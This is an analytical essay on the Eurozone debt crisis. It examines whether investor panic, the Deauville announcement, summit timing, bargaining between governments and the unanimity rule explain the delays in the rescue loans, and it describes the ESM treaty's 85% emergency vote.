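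*Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* (De Grauwe and Ji, 2013) describes how investors' doubts about a government can worsen its finances. Investors who fear that the government will have trouble paying sell its bonds and move their money to a safer country. The government's borrowing costs rise, and it cuts spending or raises taxes to cover them. This pushes the economy into recession, which reduces revenue and makes the fear more reasonable. De Grauwe and Ji compare this to a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they fear the bank will run out of cash, and so cause the shortage. Central banks stop bank runs by promising to lend, and De Grauwe wanted the ECB to do the same for governments.

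The paper's appendix contains a simple model of the government's choice. Default has a fixed cost, C, because it damages the government's reputation and makes later borrowing harder. Its benefit is that the government pays less interest and can avoid some painful budget cuts. This benefit is larger when investors already expect a default (B<sub>E</sub>) than when they do not (B<sub>U</sub>), because they will have pushed up the interest rate and made honouring the debt more painful. Both B<sub>E</sub> and B<sub>U</sub> grow when the economy suffers a larger shock.

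- If C is larger than B<sub>E</sub>, the government pays whatever investors believe. De Grauwe and Ji suggest Germany and the Netherlands as examples.
- If C is smaller than B<sub>U</sub>, it defaults whatever they believe. This could be Greece.
- If C lies between the two, the government pays when investors expect it to pay and defaults when they expect it to default. This could be Ireland, Portugal or Spain.

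#### A worked example

Suppose a government owes 120% of its country's annual income (GDP) and can afford at most 6% of GDP a year in interest. Its break-even interest rate is 6 divided by 120, or 5%.

If investors trust the government and accept a yield of 4%, it pays 4.8% of GDP in interest and survives. If they are afraid and demand 7%, it owes 8.4% of GDP and fails. The country is otherwise the same in both cases, and the investors are proved right in each. The yield may not stay at 7%, because once investors realise that the government cannot afford it, they will demand more or refuse to lend.

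This assumes that the government refinances all its debt at once at the new rate, which no euro country had to do. If it refinances only a share *s* of the debt at 7% and still pays 4% on the rest, its annual interest bill as a percentage of GDP is:

interest = 4.8 + 3.6 × *s*

The interest bill reaches the 6% limit when *s* is one-third. If the government has issued only seven-year bonds, and one-seventh of them mature each year, its interest bill is about 5.3% of GDP after one round of refinancing, 5.8% after two and 6.3% after three. It therefore stays under the limit for two years of panic and exceeds it in the third, assuming it does not add to its debt.

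On these numbers, a three-month wait for a rescue fund would add little to the government's interest bill. But a government can run out of cash much sooner. In this example it has to repay bonds worth about 17% of GDP every year, and if nobody will buy new bonds to replace them, it defaults when the next large bond matures. Longer maturities give a government more time to cope with expensive borrowing, but do not help it repay a bond that matures next week. Investors know this, so they may start selling well before the bond matures.

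### Panic or insolvency?

If De Grauwe is right, a large and credible promise of support can end the crisis, perhaps without anyone having to spend much. But new loans cannot rescue an insolvent government, one that could not repay its debts even at a normal interest rate. They only postpone the losses and shift some of them to the new lenders.

De Grauwe and Ji tested the panic theory by comparing ten euro countries with 14 "stand-alone" countries that issued their own currencies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Sweden. They used quarterly data from 2000 to the third quarter of 2011. First they estimated how much spreads depended on fundamentals, the economic conditions that affect a government's ability to pay, such as debt, growth, competitiveness and the balance of foreign trade and income. Then they looked for quarters in which spreads rose across a group of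 countries in a way these fundamentals could not explain.

Before the financial crisis, investors paid almost no attention to differences in debt. Afterwards, an extra ten percentage points of debt relative to GDP was associated with a spread about 116 basis points higher in the euro area, but only about 25 basis points higher in the stand-alone countries. By the third quarter of 2011, the shared, unexplained increase in spreads for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain had reached about five percentage points. The stand-alone countries showed no similar jump, although many had debts that were as high or growing as quickly.

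The unexplained share varied by country. Fundamentals accounted for about 60% of the rise in Greek spreads from 2008 and about half of the rise in Ireland and Portugal, but very little of it in Spain. The table shows these estimates beside the highest monthly average yield on each country's ten-year bonds. Daily yields peaked higher.

| Country | Peak month | Average ten-year yield in that month | Share of the 2008–2011 rise in spreads explained by fundamentals, according to De Grauwe and Ji |
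|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | February 2012 | About 29% | About 60% |
| Portugal | January 2012 | About 14% | About half |
| Ireland | July 2011 | About 12% | About half |
| Italy | November 2011 | About 7% | Less than half |
| Spain | July 2012 | Just under 7% | Very little |

High yields did the most immediate harm in Italy and Spain, which were still borrowing from the markets and had to pay 7% on new debt. Yields rose higher in Greece, Portugal and Ireland, but those countries were relying on rescue loans when their yields peaked, so they were not selling new ten-year bonds at those rates. The Greek yield mostly reflects how much investors expected to lose in the coming debt write-down.

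The unexplained rise in spreads may have had causes other than panic. It includes the effect of anything that hit several countries at once and that De Grauwe and Ji did not measure, such as expected bank losses or investors' fear of being repaid after official lenders. The sudden rise may also have been a late correction, if investors had wrongly treated Greek and German bonds as almost equally safe for a decade. Kataryniuk and colleagues cite several researchers who think the increase came mainly from investors looking harder at fundamentals they had previously ignored.

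Mody puts much more weight on insolvency. By early 2010 some economists were calling for a reduction of Greece's debt, but officials maintained until early 2011 that Greece could repay in full. Meanwhile, public money paid off private creditors, and budget cuts weakened the economy that had to support the debt. By the time governments agreed to a write-down, Greek debt was far higher relative to GDP and the country was in a near-depression. Mody calls this a "war of attrition" over whether private bondholders or official lenders should take the losses.

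Governments had reasons to hesitate. In *The 2012 Greek Debt Restructuring and its Aftermath*, Xafa describes a trade-off between making Greece's debt affordable early and avoiding risks such as contagion and the failure of banks that held Greek bonds. There were also doubts that Greece would carry out reforms. But if Greece was insolvent, the harmful delay was in reducing its debt, and approving the loans faster would not have solved that.

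The two sides disagree less about Greece than they may seem to, because De Grauwe and Ji also regard its debt as unsustainable. Their evidence for panic is strongest for Spain. Ireland and Portugal are hard to classify, and a solvent government can become insolvent if a panic lasts long enough.

For Italy and Spain, the size of the rescue funds mattered as well as their speed. In a July 2012 column, republished by Naked Capitalism as *Why the EU Summit Decisions may Destabilise Government Bond Markets*, De Grauwe pointed out that the ESM would have €500 billion, while Italy had close to €2,000 billion of bonds outstanding and Spain about €800 billion. The fund could have covered less than a fifth of the two countries' bonds. A fund with a known limit can even encourage investors to sell before its money runs out.

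### The Deauville announcement

Some people blamed politicians for the panic from the start, including Carmassi and Micossi in *The role of politicians in inciting financial markets to attack the eurozone* (June 2010). The best-known accusation concerns a meeting four months later at Deauville, in northern France.

There, Merkel and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, agreed that any government receiving help from the permanent rescue fund after 2013 would also have to impose losses on its private creditors. Eurozone finance ministers, who were meeting in Luxembourg at the time, had no warning. According to an account Mody quotes, the news hit them "like a bomb".

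Critics of the Deauville announcement argued that it set off the Irish crisis. A government still in trouble in 2013 might now have to default to get help, so investors had a reason to sell its bonds immediately. Irish yields rose over the following weeks, and Ireland applied for a rescue about a month after the meeting. The IMF blamed Deauville even for some of Greece's problems in a July 2011 report. EU leaders first adopted the idea in a vague form, then weakened it and in effect dropped it.

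Mody checked this story with an event study, which compares how prices moved around an announcement with how they would probably have moved without it. For each country, Mody took the average daily change in the spread over the previous 20 trading days, assumed it would have continued, and counted anything beyond that as abnormal. If a spread had been rising by 5 basis points a day and then rose by 60 over five days, the abnormal rise would be 35. The count started on 19 October 2010, the first day investors could react.

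Greece's spread had risen abnormally by almost 150 basis points by the end of the fifth day. The abnormal rises for Ireland and Portugal peaked on the third day, at 50 and 45 basis points, and then began to fade. Spain's and Italy's spreads barely moved. Portugal's rise was about one and a half times the usual variation over such a period, and there had been a larger four-day rise within the previous 20 days. The Irish yield averaged 6.44% in the five days after the announcement, down from 6.61% in the last five days of September.

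Mody concluded that Deauville was essentially a non-event, because spreads rose most where default already seemed most likely and there was no new contagion. He thinks the later increases came from the rescue strategy itself, which meant private creditors would be repaid only after a growing amount of official loans.

This is good evidence against the claim that investors panicked as soon as they heard the news, but weaker evidence that Deauville did no harm. Greece's abnormal rise of 150 basis points was large, and the comparison with late September makes the reaction to Deauville look smaller, because that was the week in which the Irish government published a sharply higher estimate of the cost of its bank rescues. A five-day window also misses any effect that built up gradually. On the first day, investors knew only that two leaders wanted bondholders to take losses. Over the next few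 weeks they learned that the other leaders had accepted the principle, but they still did not know whose bonds it would affect or how large the losses would be. Ireland's bank losses would probably have forced it to ask for help eventually anyway. Deauville may have made it do so sooner, but Mody's test cannot show whether it did.

### What happened to yields around summits

Leaders hoped their summits would calm investors. Smeets and Zimmermann (2013) tested whether they did, using daily data for France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain from autumn 2008 to April 2012. They counted a summit as a success if ten-year yields fell or share prices rose more than would have been expected without it. They also looked at the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar. Any effects were generally small and soon disappeared.

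Smeets (2013), in *EU summit meetings have had little effect on financial markets*, reports that Germany was the only one of the seven countries whose bond yield fell significantly after summits. Over the whole period, yields in France, Italy, Spain and Portugal tended to rise. Share prices in general rose only in Germany and France, while bank and other financial shares fell in Greece and Ireland. The euro did not move significantly against the dollar, which Smeets takes as a sign that investors saw a debt crisis in certain countries rather than a crisis of the currency.

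Smeets offers two explanations for the poor results. First, official forecasts for the crisis countries were often too optimistic, so investors stopped trusting plans that relied on them. Second, summits required many governments with different aims to agree on measures that were new to investors, whereas a central bank has familiar tools and goals. After the December 2011 summit, one market participant quoted in Euromoney's *Investors worry that euro summit fails to unleash ECB buying* complained about the many complex elements in earlier summit deals and said the markets wanted simplicity.

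When a summit disappointed investors, some moved their money into German bonds, which lowered Germany's borrowing costs. Germany, which had the most money at stake in the rescue funds, therefore bargained with other governments under less immediate pressure from the bond market than the countries that needed help.

*Are all euro summits the same?*, from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, looked closely at five summits between May 2010 and June 2012. It tracked the yields of Italy, Spain, France, Germany and the EFSF for five days before and after each one. Yields usually rose until two or three days before the meeting, fell for about five days and then started rising again. None of the summits brought a systematic improvement for Italy or Spain.

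At the summit of 29 June 2012, leaders agreed to set up a common banking supervisor. The relief in Italy and Spain lasted only two or three days, but yields for France, Germany and the EFSF fell by about 10% (a yield of 2% would become 1.8%) and were still lower five days later. Bruegel suggests that investors expected stronger supervision to make it easier to impose losses on banks' creditors, which would protect taxpayers in the richer countries. Other explanations are possible, since this is a simple before-and-after comparison. The comparison for May 2010 is even harder to interpret because the ECB started buying bonds three days after that summit.

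Bergman and colleagues collected 276 announcements made by the ECB, the EU and national governments between 2009 and September 2012. They looked at the cost of insuring against default by Ireland, Italy, Portugal or Spain in a three-day window around each announcement, in case investors had heard about it the day before or reacted the day after. They also adjusted for general nervousness in world markets.

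Neither announcements of rescue loans nor national budget cuts consistently moved the cost of insurance, nor did news about the EFSF and ESM taken as a whole. Some ECB measures had clearer effects, as did a November 2011 proposal for closer checks on national budgets, after which the cost fell by about 25 basis points. But that estimate comes from a single announcement, and other news in the same few days could have affected it.

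They also looked at the stages of the slower decisions separately. The cost of insurance fell by about 11 basis points when the EFSF was formally created in June 2010, and rose by about 9 when leaders first decided to create the ESM. They could not isolate the effect of the original EFSF announcement, because it coincided with the start of the ECB's bond purchases. The fall in June suggests that investors had not fully trusted governments to keep the promise they made in May.

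### What event studies miss about delay

An event study measures only how far an announcement differs from what investors already expected. Bergman and colleagues warn that a policy with no visible effect may have been exactly what investors expected, or may have disappointed them because they had hoped for more. These results therefore do not show that summits did not matter, or that it made little difference how long they took to produce a decision.

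Suppose investors demand a yield of 6% if they expect no rescue and 5% if they expect a full one. Before a summit they think the two outcomes are equally likely, so the yield is about 5.5%. Leaders agree on a partial rescue, and the yield settles at 5.7%. In an event study, the summit would look like a failure because the yield rose by 20 basis points, even though the government can now borrow more cheaply than if the leaders had agreed on nothing.

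Suppose the leaders could have agreed on the full rescue three months earlier. If the government sold €10 billion of ten-year bonds during those months at 5.5% instead of 5%, it will pay an extra €50 million a year for ten years because of the delay. A three-day window around the summit does not capture that cost, the investments that firms cancelled while they waited, or the savings that people moved to banks abroad. To measure these losses, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened if governments had decided sooner, which is much harder than comparing yields on two dates.

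Leaders also tended to meet when markets were already in trouble. Yields that have just jumped often fall back a little even if nobody acts, so an emergency summit may not have caused the brief improvement that followed it. But yields that kept rising after a summit might have risen even faster without it.

Kataryniuk and colleagues, writing for Spain's central bank, come closest to testing whether delay mattered. They read the published documents from 516 meetings of EU leaders and finance ministers between January 2010 and March 2020, and separated final decisions from discussions. Final decisions on closer financial integration lowered spreads in the weaker euro countries by reducing those countries' own yields, not by raising yields in Germany and other strong countries. Earlier discussions of the same subjects had no reliable effect.

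This fits Smeets and Zimmermann's results better than it first appears. Many summits produced no final decision, so the average effect across all of them could be close to zero even if the decisions themselves helped. The two groups also studied different periods, and most of the ten years that Kataryniuk and colleagues covered came after the worst of the crisis. Their result may therefore be a better guide to the slower reforms that followed than to a week of panic in 2011.

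If the same pattern held during the crisis, being close to an agreement did little to reassure investors. They had seen ministers reject one design after another and parliaments reopen deals that leaders had announced. Investors who bought Italian or Spanish bonds counting on a measure were taking a risk until every government that could block it had accepted it.

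## Was the unanimity rule the cause of the delay?

Some officials blamed the rule during the crisis. In *European democracies and decision-making in times of crisis*, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi (2011), then a member of the ECB's Executive Board, compared the European rescue funds with the IMF, which can approve a loan without the consent of every member of its Executive Board. He found it odd that European governments accepted majority voting at the IMF but insisted on unanimity among themselves. He also recalled that the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, where any member of the legislature could block a decision, did not survive.

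But the same speech gives examples of delay without unanimity. The US Congress at first voted down a bank rescue in September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers collapsed. In the summer of 2011, American politicians openly discussed a default during a dispute over the debt ceiling. Congress can settle either matter by majority vote.

A veto lets a government hold up a decision, but the government also needs a reason to use it. Researchers and officials have suggested several, including conflict over who would pay, fear of voters and a wish to keep borrowers under pressure. The unanimity rule caused a delay only if the same governments, with the same reasons, would have decided sooner under a different rule.

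### The joint-decision trap

The best-known theory of how unanimity affects European decisions predates the euro. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community, the EU's predecessor, neither fell apart nor made much progress. He had found a similar pattern in West Germany, where the federal and state governments ran joint programmes in areas such as university construction and regional aid. The trap arises when member governments take the central decisions themselves and must take them unanimously.

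The effect of a unanimity rule depends heavily on the default, which is what happens if governments make no decision. When governments first consider working together, the default is that each goes its own way, so a unanimous agreement should leave all of them better off. Once they have a common policy, the default is that it continues, so a single government that still prefers it can keep it in place even if circumstances change and it stops working. Scharpf's main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which produced huge food surpluses at the expense of consumers and taxpayers.

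Scharpf thought that governments could still do well under unanimity through "problem solving", in which they look for the best solution first and keep the division of costs out of the argument. More often they bargain, and each compares a proposal with what it would get without an agreement. Suppose a large programme is worth 6 to country A, 5 to country B and −1 to country C, while a small programme is worth 1 to each. C will veto the large programme, so they settle for the small one and gain 3 in total instead of 10.

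A and B could pay C to change its mind, but Scharpf lists several situations in which this is difficult. C's loss may be a loss of sovereignty, which has no price. The losses may be certain while the benefits are vague. Or all three countries may face losses, and be so busy avoiding their own that they fail to prevent a larger common one.

Scharpf's theory is about bad decisions more than slow ones. He expected governments to be under strong pressure to agree, and to settle for something worse than they could have had. The crisis provides several examples. The interest rates on the first Greek loans made it harder for Greece to recover, the EFSF could not lend its full headline amount of €440 billion, and no country used the leverage vehicles of 2011.

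The theory fits early 2010 less well. The euro governments had no existing rescue policy to get stuck with, and Scharpf excludes one-off decisions from the trap. If they failed to agree, Greece would probably default and other countries might follow. When the consequences of not agreeing get worse every day, reluctant governments also come under pressure to settle, as they did over the weekend of 7–10 May. By 2011 the situation was closer to the one Scharpf described. The governments had a rescue fund that had become too small, and it would stay that way until every member agreed to enlarge it.

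### Seventeen parliaments

Unanimity can also slow a decision that nobody opposes, because everyone has to wait for the slowest member. The EFSF enlargement needed approval in all 17 euro countries. Suppose their parliaments start on the same day, act independently and take four weeks each on average. Suppose also that their times follow an exponential distribution, so a parliament still debating after six weeks can expect to need another four, the same as one that has just begun.

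With 17 parliaments at work, the first approval takes 4/17 of a week on average, or less than two days. With 16 left, the next takes another 4/16 of a week, and so on. The last parliament takes four more weeks by itself. The average time until all of them have finished is:

4 × (1/17 + 1/16 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 13.8 weeks

The fourteenth approval comes after about 6.4 weeks. A rule requiring 14 approvals would therefore cut the wait by more than half, even though no parliament is slower than the others on average.

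None of these assumptions holds for real parliaments. They have committee stages and fixed timetables, so few can finish in two days. They take their summer breaks at about the same time, which delays many of them together. Some wait for a specific event, as the Bundestag did for a court ruling in 2011 and the Slovak opposition did for an early election. Parliaments that are among the last to vote also come under pressure from the rest.

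The enlargement took 12 weeks, close to the 13.8 weeks in the example, but the approvals were spaced very differently. In the example, the first 11 parliaments finish in about four weeks and the other six need almost ten more. In 2011, the first 11 countries took ten weeks to ratify, and the other six finished within the next 13 days. A threshold of 14 countries would have saved between two and 13 days, compared with more than seven weeks in the example.

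The original EFSF could open once states with 90% of the guarantees had completed their procedures, which took 86 days. The enlargement required every state to complete its procedures and took 84 days. The stricter rule does not seem to have made ratification much slower, although the two cases are not identical, since in 2010 officials also had to set up a company.

### Who would pay?

Parliaments can ratify a deal only after governments have made one, and the governments disagreed about who should bear the cost. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig compared their bargaining to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Benczes (2017) sets out this argument in *Wait, see and hope* and then disputes it.

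All the euro governments wanted to save the euro, but each wanted others to pay for it. The table ranks the possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), listing the creditors' ranking before the borrowers'.

| | Borrowers give way | Borrowers hold out |
|---|---|---|
| **Creditors give way** | 3, 3 (they share the cost) | 2, 4 (creditors bear most of it) |
| **Creditors hold out** | 4, 2 (borrowers bear most of it) | 1, 1 (the euro area breaks up) |

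Each side does better by giving way if it expects the other to hold out, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1, and by holding out if it expects the other to give way. So there are two stable results, and in both one side bears most of the cost. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it cannot give way. Germany could point to its constitutional court and its voters, and Greece to the damage its default would do to everyone else. Schimmelfennig concluded that most of the cost fell on the borrowers because they depended on the creditors more than the creditors depended on them.

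This version of the game of chicken does not model time, so it can help explain who gave way but not why it took months. That is a better reason to look for another model than Benczes's objection that the game does not fit because no euro government seriously considered leaving the euro or defaulting. The objection is weak, since drivers playing chicken do not want to crash either.

Benczes prefers the war of attrition, a game in which both sides lose something for as long as they wait and neither knows how long the other can hold out. The economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen had used the model to explain why coalition governments put off budget reforms that would benefit the whole country. In their account, each party hopes that another party's voters will pay.

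Suppose the side that gives in will pay €20 billion towards a rescue and the other side will pay €5 billion. Each week of waiting costs the creditors €1 billion. If they give in now, they pay €20 billion. If they wait one more week and then give in unless the borrower has done so first, their expected cost in billions is:

1 + 5*p* + 20 × (1 − *p*) = 21 − 15*p*

Here *p* is the probability that the borrower gives in during that week. Waiting is cheaper if *p* is above 1/15, or about 7%, so even a small chance is enough to make the creditors wait. If a market panic raises their weekly cost to €5 billion, waiting is cheaper only if *p* is above 1/3.

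The first Greek rescue followed this pattern fairly closely. Papandreou's government was slow to apply because it knew that a loan would come with harsh conditions. Germany was slow to commit because waiting still did little harm. Waiting became much more harmful on 27 April, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greek bonds to junk status. Greece and the lenders reached a deal five days later. Benczes accepts that the period between Greece's application and the deal came closest to a game of chicken.

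Creditors have an advantage in such a contest. Frieden and Walter (2018) explain in *Analyzing Inter-State Negotiations in the Eurozone Crisis and Beyond* that a government's bargaining power depends on how bad the outcome would be for it without an agreement and how long it can wait. Greece had to repay bonds worth more than €8 billion on 19 May 2010 and could not afford to borrow the money from investors, while Germany had no such deadline.

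The voting rule has little to do with this part of the delay. A war of attrition needs two sides that can each refuse a deal. Greece and the lenders could each have refused under any voting rule, because the lenders had to offer the loan and Greece had to accept it. Unanimity also makes similar contests possible among the lenders. The argument in May 2010 over who would control the new fund was one, but it lasted only a weekend.

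### What German voters believed

Schneider and Slantchev (2017), in *The Domestic Politics of International Cooperation*, argue that by mid-April 2010 Germany was no longer gaining anything by holding out for better terms. The leaders had agreed in March to bring in the IMF, as Germany wanted. Schäuble said that negotiators had settled the outline of Greece's budget cuts by mid-April. On 11 April the finance ministers fixed the loan terms, and Germany gave up its demand for market interest rates. Germany also could not pass its costs on to the other lenders, because a formula fixed each country's share. Yet in late April, Merkel was still saying that Germany would decide only after Greece had finished negotiating its programme.

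Schneider and Slantchev think Merkel was trying to delay until after an election. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, was due to vote on 9 May. If Merkel's coalition was defeated there, it would lose its majority in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, and this would endanger planned tax and health reforms. In a March poll, 76% of Germans were against helping Greece, while majorities in Italy, Spain and France were in favour. Two-thirds of Germans were confident that their own country could not end up in Greece's position.

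Newspapers and opposition politicians suspected at the time that the delay had an electoral motive. But voters who can see a rescue coming have no obvious reason to reward a government for postponing it. Schneider and Slantchev address this difficulty with a model of what voters can learn from how a government behaves.

In the model, two governments face a crisis that is either mild and will pass, or serious and will get worse until somebody pays for a rescue. Only the governments know which kind it is. Voters want a rescue only if the crisis is serious, but before they vote they can see only whether each government has acted. Schneider and Slantchev call a government "nationalist" if it minds the cost of a rescue as much as its voters do, and "internationalist" if it minds less.

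Suppose most voters think the crisis is mild, so they plan to re-elect a government that does nothing and remove one that acts. They know a nationalist government would not pay for an unnecessary rescue, so if it acts, they conclude that the crisis is serious and keep it in office. An internationalist government would pay for a rescue even in a mild crisis, so voters learn nothing when it acts. They would remove it for acting, and because it expects this, it waits even when it knows the crisis is serious.

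Germany was among the countries with the most to gain from saving the euro, and everyone knew that Merkel's government was committed to saving it. For that reason, Merkel could not persuade sceptical voters that a rescue was necessary just by saying so.

Such a government will not wait indefinitely. Suppose that being in office is worth 100 points to it and that a rescue costs 90 points, but it counts only 30% of that cost, or 27 points. If it acts alone before the election, it loses office and ends up with −27 points. If it waits, it stays in office and later splits the cost equally with the other government, which leaves it with 100 − 13.5 = 86.5 points, minus any damage from the crisis. It is therefore better off waiting if it expects the damage to be less than 113.5 points.

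According to Schneider and Slantchev, the downgrades of Greece, Portugal and Spain on 27 and 28 April convinced Merkel that the damage would exceed this limit. The government introduced its rescue law on 3 May and parliament passed it on 7 May, two days before the state election. Merkel now told voters that helping Greece would protect Germany too, but few of them changed their minds. Her party, the Christian Democrats, lost 10.2 percentage points compared with the previous election, its worst defeat in the state. The coalition also lost its majority in the Bundesrat.

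Schneider and Slantchev also use the defeat to argue that the German government had not simply misjudged the danger. Merkel had been the toughest leader on Greece, so an honest change of mind should have been persuasive. German banks had about $44 billion at stake in Greece, which gave the government good reason to study the risk.

However, in a later speech, *A Comprehensive Strategy for the Stabilization of the Economic and Monetary Union*, Germany's finance minister, Schäuble, presumed that most people had never imagined that a debt crisis in a relatively small country could affect the whole euro area. A minister has an interest in saying this, because it makes a delay look like an honest mistake. But in May 2010 the German parliament asked Trichet and Strauss-Kahn to explain the risks, and Bini Smaghi took this as a sign that the danger was hard to see from Germany, where the economy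 was recovering.

There was less delay for the election to explain than Schneider and Slantchev suggest. Greece did not apply until 23 April, and the ministers approved the loans nine days later. If Germany was stalling because of the election, it must have done most of that before Greece applied, while it was resisting a firm promise and insisting that Greece could manage alone. The model is also hard to disprove, because nobody can observe how much damage Merkel expected. Any delay can be explained by assuming that she expected damage below the model's limit, and any action by assuming that she expected damage above it.

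Frieden and Walter report some evidence that voters were not important. Researchers compared governments' positions on 47 proposals for reforming the euro area and found that public opinion did not shape those positions. The interests of each country's financial industry had more influence, and unemployment and the strength of the national parliament also mattered. This does not rule out an electoral motive in April 2010, since a government may want the same policy before and after an election but prefer to announce it afterwards.

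Frieden and Walter also point out that several other countries took positions at least as hard as Germany's, and that a government can let a more powerful one argue on its behalf. Schneider and Slantchev describe Germany as the lone holdout in the spring of 2010, but if other creditors were letting Germany argue for them, the rescue might have been slow even without a German election.

### Waiting on purpose

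Merkel did not accept that she had been stalling for votes. On 5 May 2010 she told parliament that "a good European is not necessarily the one who helps quickly". She also said that helping Greece before it had announced new cuts would have unsettled the markets. On this view, the delay was part of the policy, because a government that is sure of a rescue has less reason to make painful reforms. The lenders therefore had to leave some doubt about whether they would lend.

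The requirement that loans be a last resort also caused delay, whether or not anyone wanted to wait, because lenders who may help only when nothing else will work have to wait until everything else has visibly failed. In the ESM's history, Schäuble explains that euro countries may support one another on strict terms when nothing else would keep the currency union stable. He was defending the legality of the loans and did not say that delay was useful in itself.

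Rolf Strauch, the EFSF's chief economist, told the European Stability Mechanism that easier access to loans would have been impossible to defend politically in the Netherlands, Finland or Germany, and might have been struck down in court. Buti complained about "procrastinating", but he similarly thought the governments would cross their own red lines only once they were "backed against the wall".

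These remarks explain why lenders put up with delay, but they are weaker evidence that the lenders used it as a tool. A clearer case of deliberate delay came in the summer of 2012, when Greece was far behind on its promised reforms. Schneider and Slantchev recount that the lenders held back a payment of €31.5 billion, and the euro governments announced that they would not decide on any further money until their inspectors were satisfied. Lenders can impose this kind of delay under majority voting too, if most of them agree that the borrower should wait.

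Bini Smaghi thought that acting late was a mistake even from the creditors' point of view. He argued that Greece would have needed milder budget cuts and a smaller loan if it and the other euro governments had acted several months before May 2010. He also expected late decisions to lead to further delay, because governments in a hurry adopt partial solutions that soon need replacing, and people grow tired of reform. Politicians then have to warn voters that the currency is in danger, and the warning frightens investors.

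The growth of the Greek package from €45 billion on 11 April to €110 billion on 2 May gives Bini Smaghi's argument less support than it seems to, because the April figure covered only the first year and the May figure covered three. His argument is plausible, but it relies on comparing what happened with an early rescue that nobody tried, and it is hard to know whether Greece would have accepted the same reforms in February, when it could still borrow.

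### What a majority vote would have changed

The table shows which of these governments could have blocked a rescue decision if their votes had been weighted by their shares of the EFSF guarantees.

| Share of guarantees needed to approve | Slovakia (1%) | Finland (about 2%) | Germany (27%) | Germany, the Netherlands and Finland (just over a third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | No | No | No | No |
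| Two-thirds | No | No | No | Yes |
| 85% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any of these majorities would have overridden Slovakia or Finland. Germany alone could have blocked a decision if the threshold was above about 73%. Germany would hardly have joined a fund in which a simple majority could outvote all three creditors, and without Germany the fund would have lost more than a quarter of its guarantees, including the ones investors trusted most. The realistic alternative to unanimity was therefore a high threshold that left Germany with a veto.

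Such a threshold would have made almost no difference to the first Greek loans, because Germany was the main holdout. Each government also made its own loan, and a vote by the others could not have forced it to lend, as Slovakia showed when it dropped out. Schneider and Slantchev see Slovakia's refusal as a way of shifting the bill to the other lenders, who were going to rescue Greece anyway.

Majority voting would not have opened the EFSF any sooner in 2010, since the fund already needed only 90% of the guarantees. In 2011, a similar threshold would have let the enlargement go ahead a few days sooner, without Slovakia. Radičová would also not have had to offer a small coalition partner a veto over loans to the whole euro area. But a majority could not have raised Slovakia's guarantee without the Slovak parliament's approval, so the enlarged fund would have been slightly smaller.

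Under a weighted majority, the other governments could also have outvoted Finland on its demand for collateral, unless Germany or several other creditors had taken its side.

Most of the 114 days for the leverage vehicles went to designing and setting them up after the leaders had agreed. A vote might have changed the method they chose in October 2011, but France's alternative, a banking licence, conflicted with a treaty ban that ministers could not have set aside by majority. In the second Greek rescue, the governments also had to negotiate with private bondholders, who were outside the voting system.

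The longest remaining gap is the 132 days between the first agreement to increase the EFSF's lending capacity, in March 2011, and the July summit that added its new powers. Satisfying individual governments may have taken some of that time, but the dates alone cannot show how much, or which proposals officials dropped because they knew that one government would refuse. Frieden and Walter note that far-reaching ideas, such as a thorough reduction of debts, never reached the formal negotiations. They attribute such control over the agenda to powerful states, which would have kept much of it under weighted voting.

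The unanimity rule directly caused a few days of delay in October 2011 and an unknown part of the delay from the bargaining before that. It caused very little of the three-month delay before the first Greek loan, because Germany would have had to agree under any realistic rule. The rule probably did more harm by weakening the agreements. Measures that every lender could accept were often too small or too awkward to use, and governments were negotiating replacements within months. A weighted majority would have helped with this only when the most reluctant lender was a small country without large allies.

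## How did governments loosen the unanimity rule?

After Slovakia's vote in October 2011, several euro governments wanted a rescue fund that one small parliament could not stop. They kept unanimity as the normal rule for loans but added ways to act when a member refused or was slow. Most of these exceptions are in the treaty that created the ESM, the permanent rescue fund.

### A treaty outside the EU

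On 17 December 2010, EU leaders agreed that the euro countries needed a permanent fund to replace the EFSF, and they drafted an amendment to the EU treaty to settle doubts about the no-bailout clause. The amendment allows euro countries to set up a stability mechanism and use it, on strict conditions, "if indispensable to safeguard the stability of the euro area as a whole".

All 27 EU members had to ratify the amendment, including the ten that did not use the euro. The Czech Republic ratified last, and the amendment took effect only on 1 May 2013, almost seven months after the ESM opened. The governments had avoided this wait, and the vetoes of the ten non-euro members, by creating the fund through a separate treaty among the 17 euro countries. Vítor Gaspar, Portugal's finance minister from 2011, told the ESM that a new institution inside the EU would have taken "much, much longer". The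 separate treaty also preserved the vetoes of the 17, and Buti pointed to the appeal of leaving national governments and parliaments "a capacity to stop" the fund.

The ESM also gave its members fewer occasions to use a veto. Each enlargement of the EFSF had required new guarantees and a new round of ratifications. The ESM's members instead promised €700 billion of capital in advance. They would pay in €80 billion, and the fund could call on the other €620 billion if needed. The ESM treaty also lets the finance ministers on the fund's Board of Governors add new kinds of assistance without an amendment. The ministers still have to agree unanimously, and some must consult their parliaments first, but they do not need 17 ratifications as they did in 2011.

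Slovakia complained that poor countries were paying too much, and governments responded by lowering their contributions rather than changing the voting rule. A member whose national income per head is below 75% of the EU average contributes less capital to the ESM for its first 12 years in the euro. Slovakia's share was 0.82% of the ESM's capital, compared with 1% of the EFSF's guarantees.

Finance ministers signed the treaty on 11 July 2011, but this version never took effect. Leaders widened the powers of the rescue funds ten days later and changed the voting rules in December, so ministers signed a second version on 2 February 2012.

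### The 85% emergency vote

The first version of the European Stability Mechanism treaty required unanimity for every loan. Angel, who drafted the treaty for the Commission, recalled that it took "several attempts" to change the rule. On 9 December 2011, with investors selling Italian and Spanish bonds, euro area leaders agreed to an exception.

The *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2012) still normally requires unanimity among the members voting on a loan, which it calls mutual agreement. As in the EFSF, abstentions do not count against a loan. An emergency procedure lowers the threshold to 85% of the votes cast if the Commission and the ECB both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area. Governments cannot start this procedure themselves.

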